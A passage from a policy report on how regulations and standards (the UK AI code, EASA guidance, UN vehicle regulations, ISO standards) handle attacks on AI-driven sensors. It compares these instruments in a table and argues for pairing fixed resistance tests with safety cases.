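The UK published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, which became the basis for a 16-page European standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). The code calls for developers to analyse threats and test their systems, and its examples of AI-specific risks include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

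The UK's binding rules are more general. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends these rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. These reports could give better evidence of how often people attack sensors, but only if operators recognise when an attack caused a sensor error.

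### Machine learning in aviation

Aviation has some of the strictest numerical safety targets. For large aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. This target covers faults, not attacks. Nobody can verify it by test flights alone, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, which they cannot do in the same way for a neural network.

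In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, in which it asks applicants to assess security threats specific to machine learning. It proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. The European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in July 2026. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA treats models that stay fixed after training separately from models that keep learning in use.

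### Does any instrument set a measurable level?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 | Attacks on inputs | Evidence | Pass level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Names adversarial examples | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | "Appropriate" |
| prEN 18282 | Nobody, but may support compliance with Article 15 | Draft | Names adversarial examples and model evasion | Risk analysis and adversarial tests | Has a short clause on acceptance criteria |
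| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | In force | Names false messages and manipulated sensor data | Risk assessment, document checks and sample tests | Each authority adopts its own |
| UN Regulation 185 | Makers of driverless vehicles | Adopted, probably in force from early 2027 | Focuses on driving safety | Safety case, tests and monitoring | A competent human driver |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Nobody directly | Published | Covers attacks on vehicle electronics | Threat analysis and tests | None |
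| ISO 21448 | Nobody directly | Published | Excludes cybersecurity threats | Analysis and tests of design weaknesses | Developer sets the criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody directly | Published | Focuses on errors in AI components | Safety argument | None common to all systems |
| UL 4600 | Nobody directly | Published | Focuses on the safety of the whole product | Safety case | None |
| CISA principles, NIST framework and UK code | Nobody | Published | Cover AI security risks in general | Risk management | None |
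| UK rules for essential services | Operators of essential services | In force, with a bill to extend them | Not specific to AI | Security measures and incident reports | "Appropriate and proportionate" |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Nobody directly | Published, with detailed specifications proposed | Covers threats specific to machine learning | Learning assurance and risk assessment | None for sensor attacks |

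None of these instruments sets a common, measurable level of resistance to sensor attacks, though two come close. Authorities that apply Regulation 155 must set their own minimum levels, and the European draft standard could still gain firmer acceptance criteria.

Rules in neighbouring fields show that regulators can set such levels. UN Regulation 10 requires vehicles to keep working safely in a radio field of 30 volts per metre across most of the band from 20 to 2,000 megahertz. In biometrics, the 2017 version of the US identity guidelines recommended that a system stop at least 90% of attempts with each relevant kind of fake.

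Meeting either fixed level does not rule out a successful attack. A system that stops 90% of attempts will probably still fail against an attacker who can keep trying, and researchers have disrupted LiDARs that had passed strict electromagnetic tests.

### Fixed thresholds or safety cases?

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that buyers and regulators could compare products. Without them, a manufacturer that pays for better protection has no accepted way to prove it, and one that does not can still call its protection "appropriate". A threshold is also easier to enforce, because the authority can point to a failed test instead of having to argue that the protection is inadequate.

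Such a test need not take long. A regulator could require a vehicle to stop before a dummy pedestrian while a standard laser unit floods its LiDAR. If the vehicle stops in every one of 59 independent runs, its failure rate in that test is below 5% at 95% confidence. At five minutes a run, this would take about five hours.

However, manufacturers may design only for the test, and an attacker can use a different laser from the one tested. The rule may also focus on the wrong danger, as one based on the early sticker experiments would have done, and amending an international regulation takes much longer than inventing a new attack.

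A safety case can be specific to a service and its surroundings. The developer of a hospital shuttle, for example, has to explain why it is safe on its route, at its speed and with its fallback. The developer can also update the argument to cover new attacks without waiting for the law to change. But the developer chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and has an interest in the outcome. Reviewers need enough expertise to notice what is missing, and two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same vehicle.

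Regulators should probably require both fixed tests and a safety case. Fixed tests could set a minimum for well-understood physical attacks, such as flooding a LiDAR or sending ultrasonic commands to a microphone. They should specify the outcome, such as stopping in time, and leave the choice of defence to the designer, which would avoid the problem that SAE International raised about satellite authentication. A technical body should be able to update the tests every year or two without amending the regulation. The safety case would cover everything else and would have to include results from an outside team that knew the defences.

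Cities, hospitals and utilities can write these requirements into their purchase contracts now. The contracts can also cover systems that fall under the AI Act's exemption for existing models.
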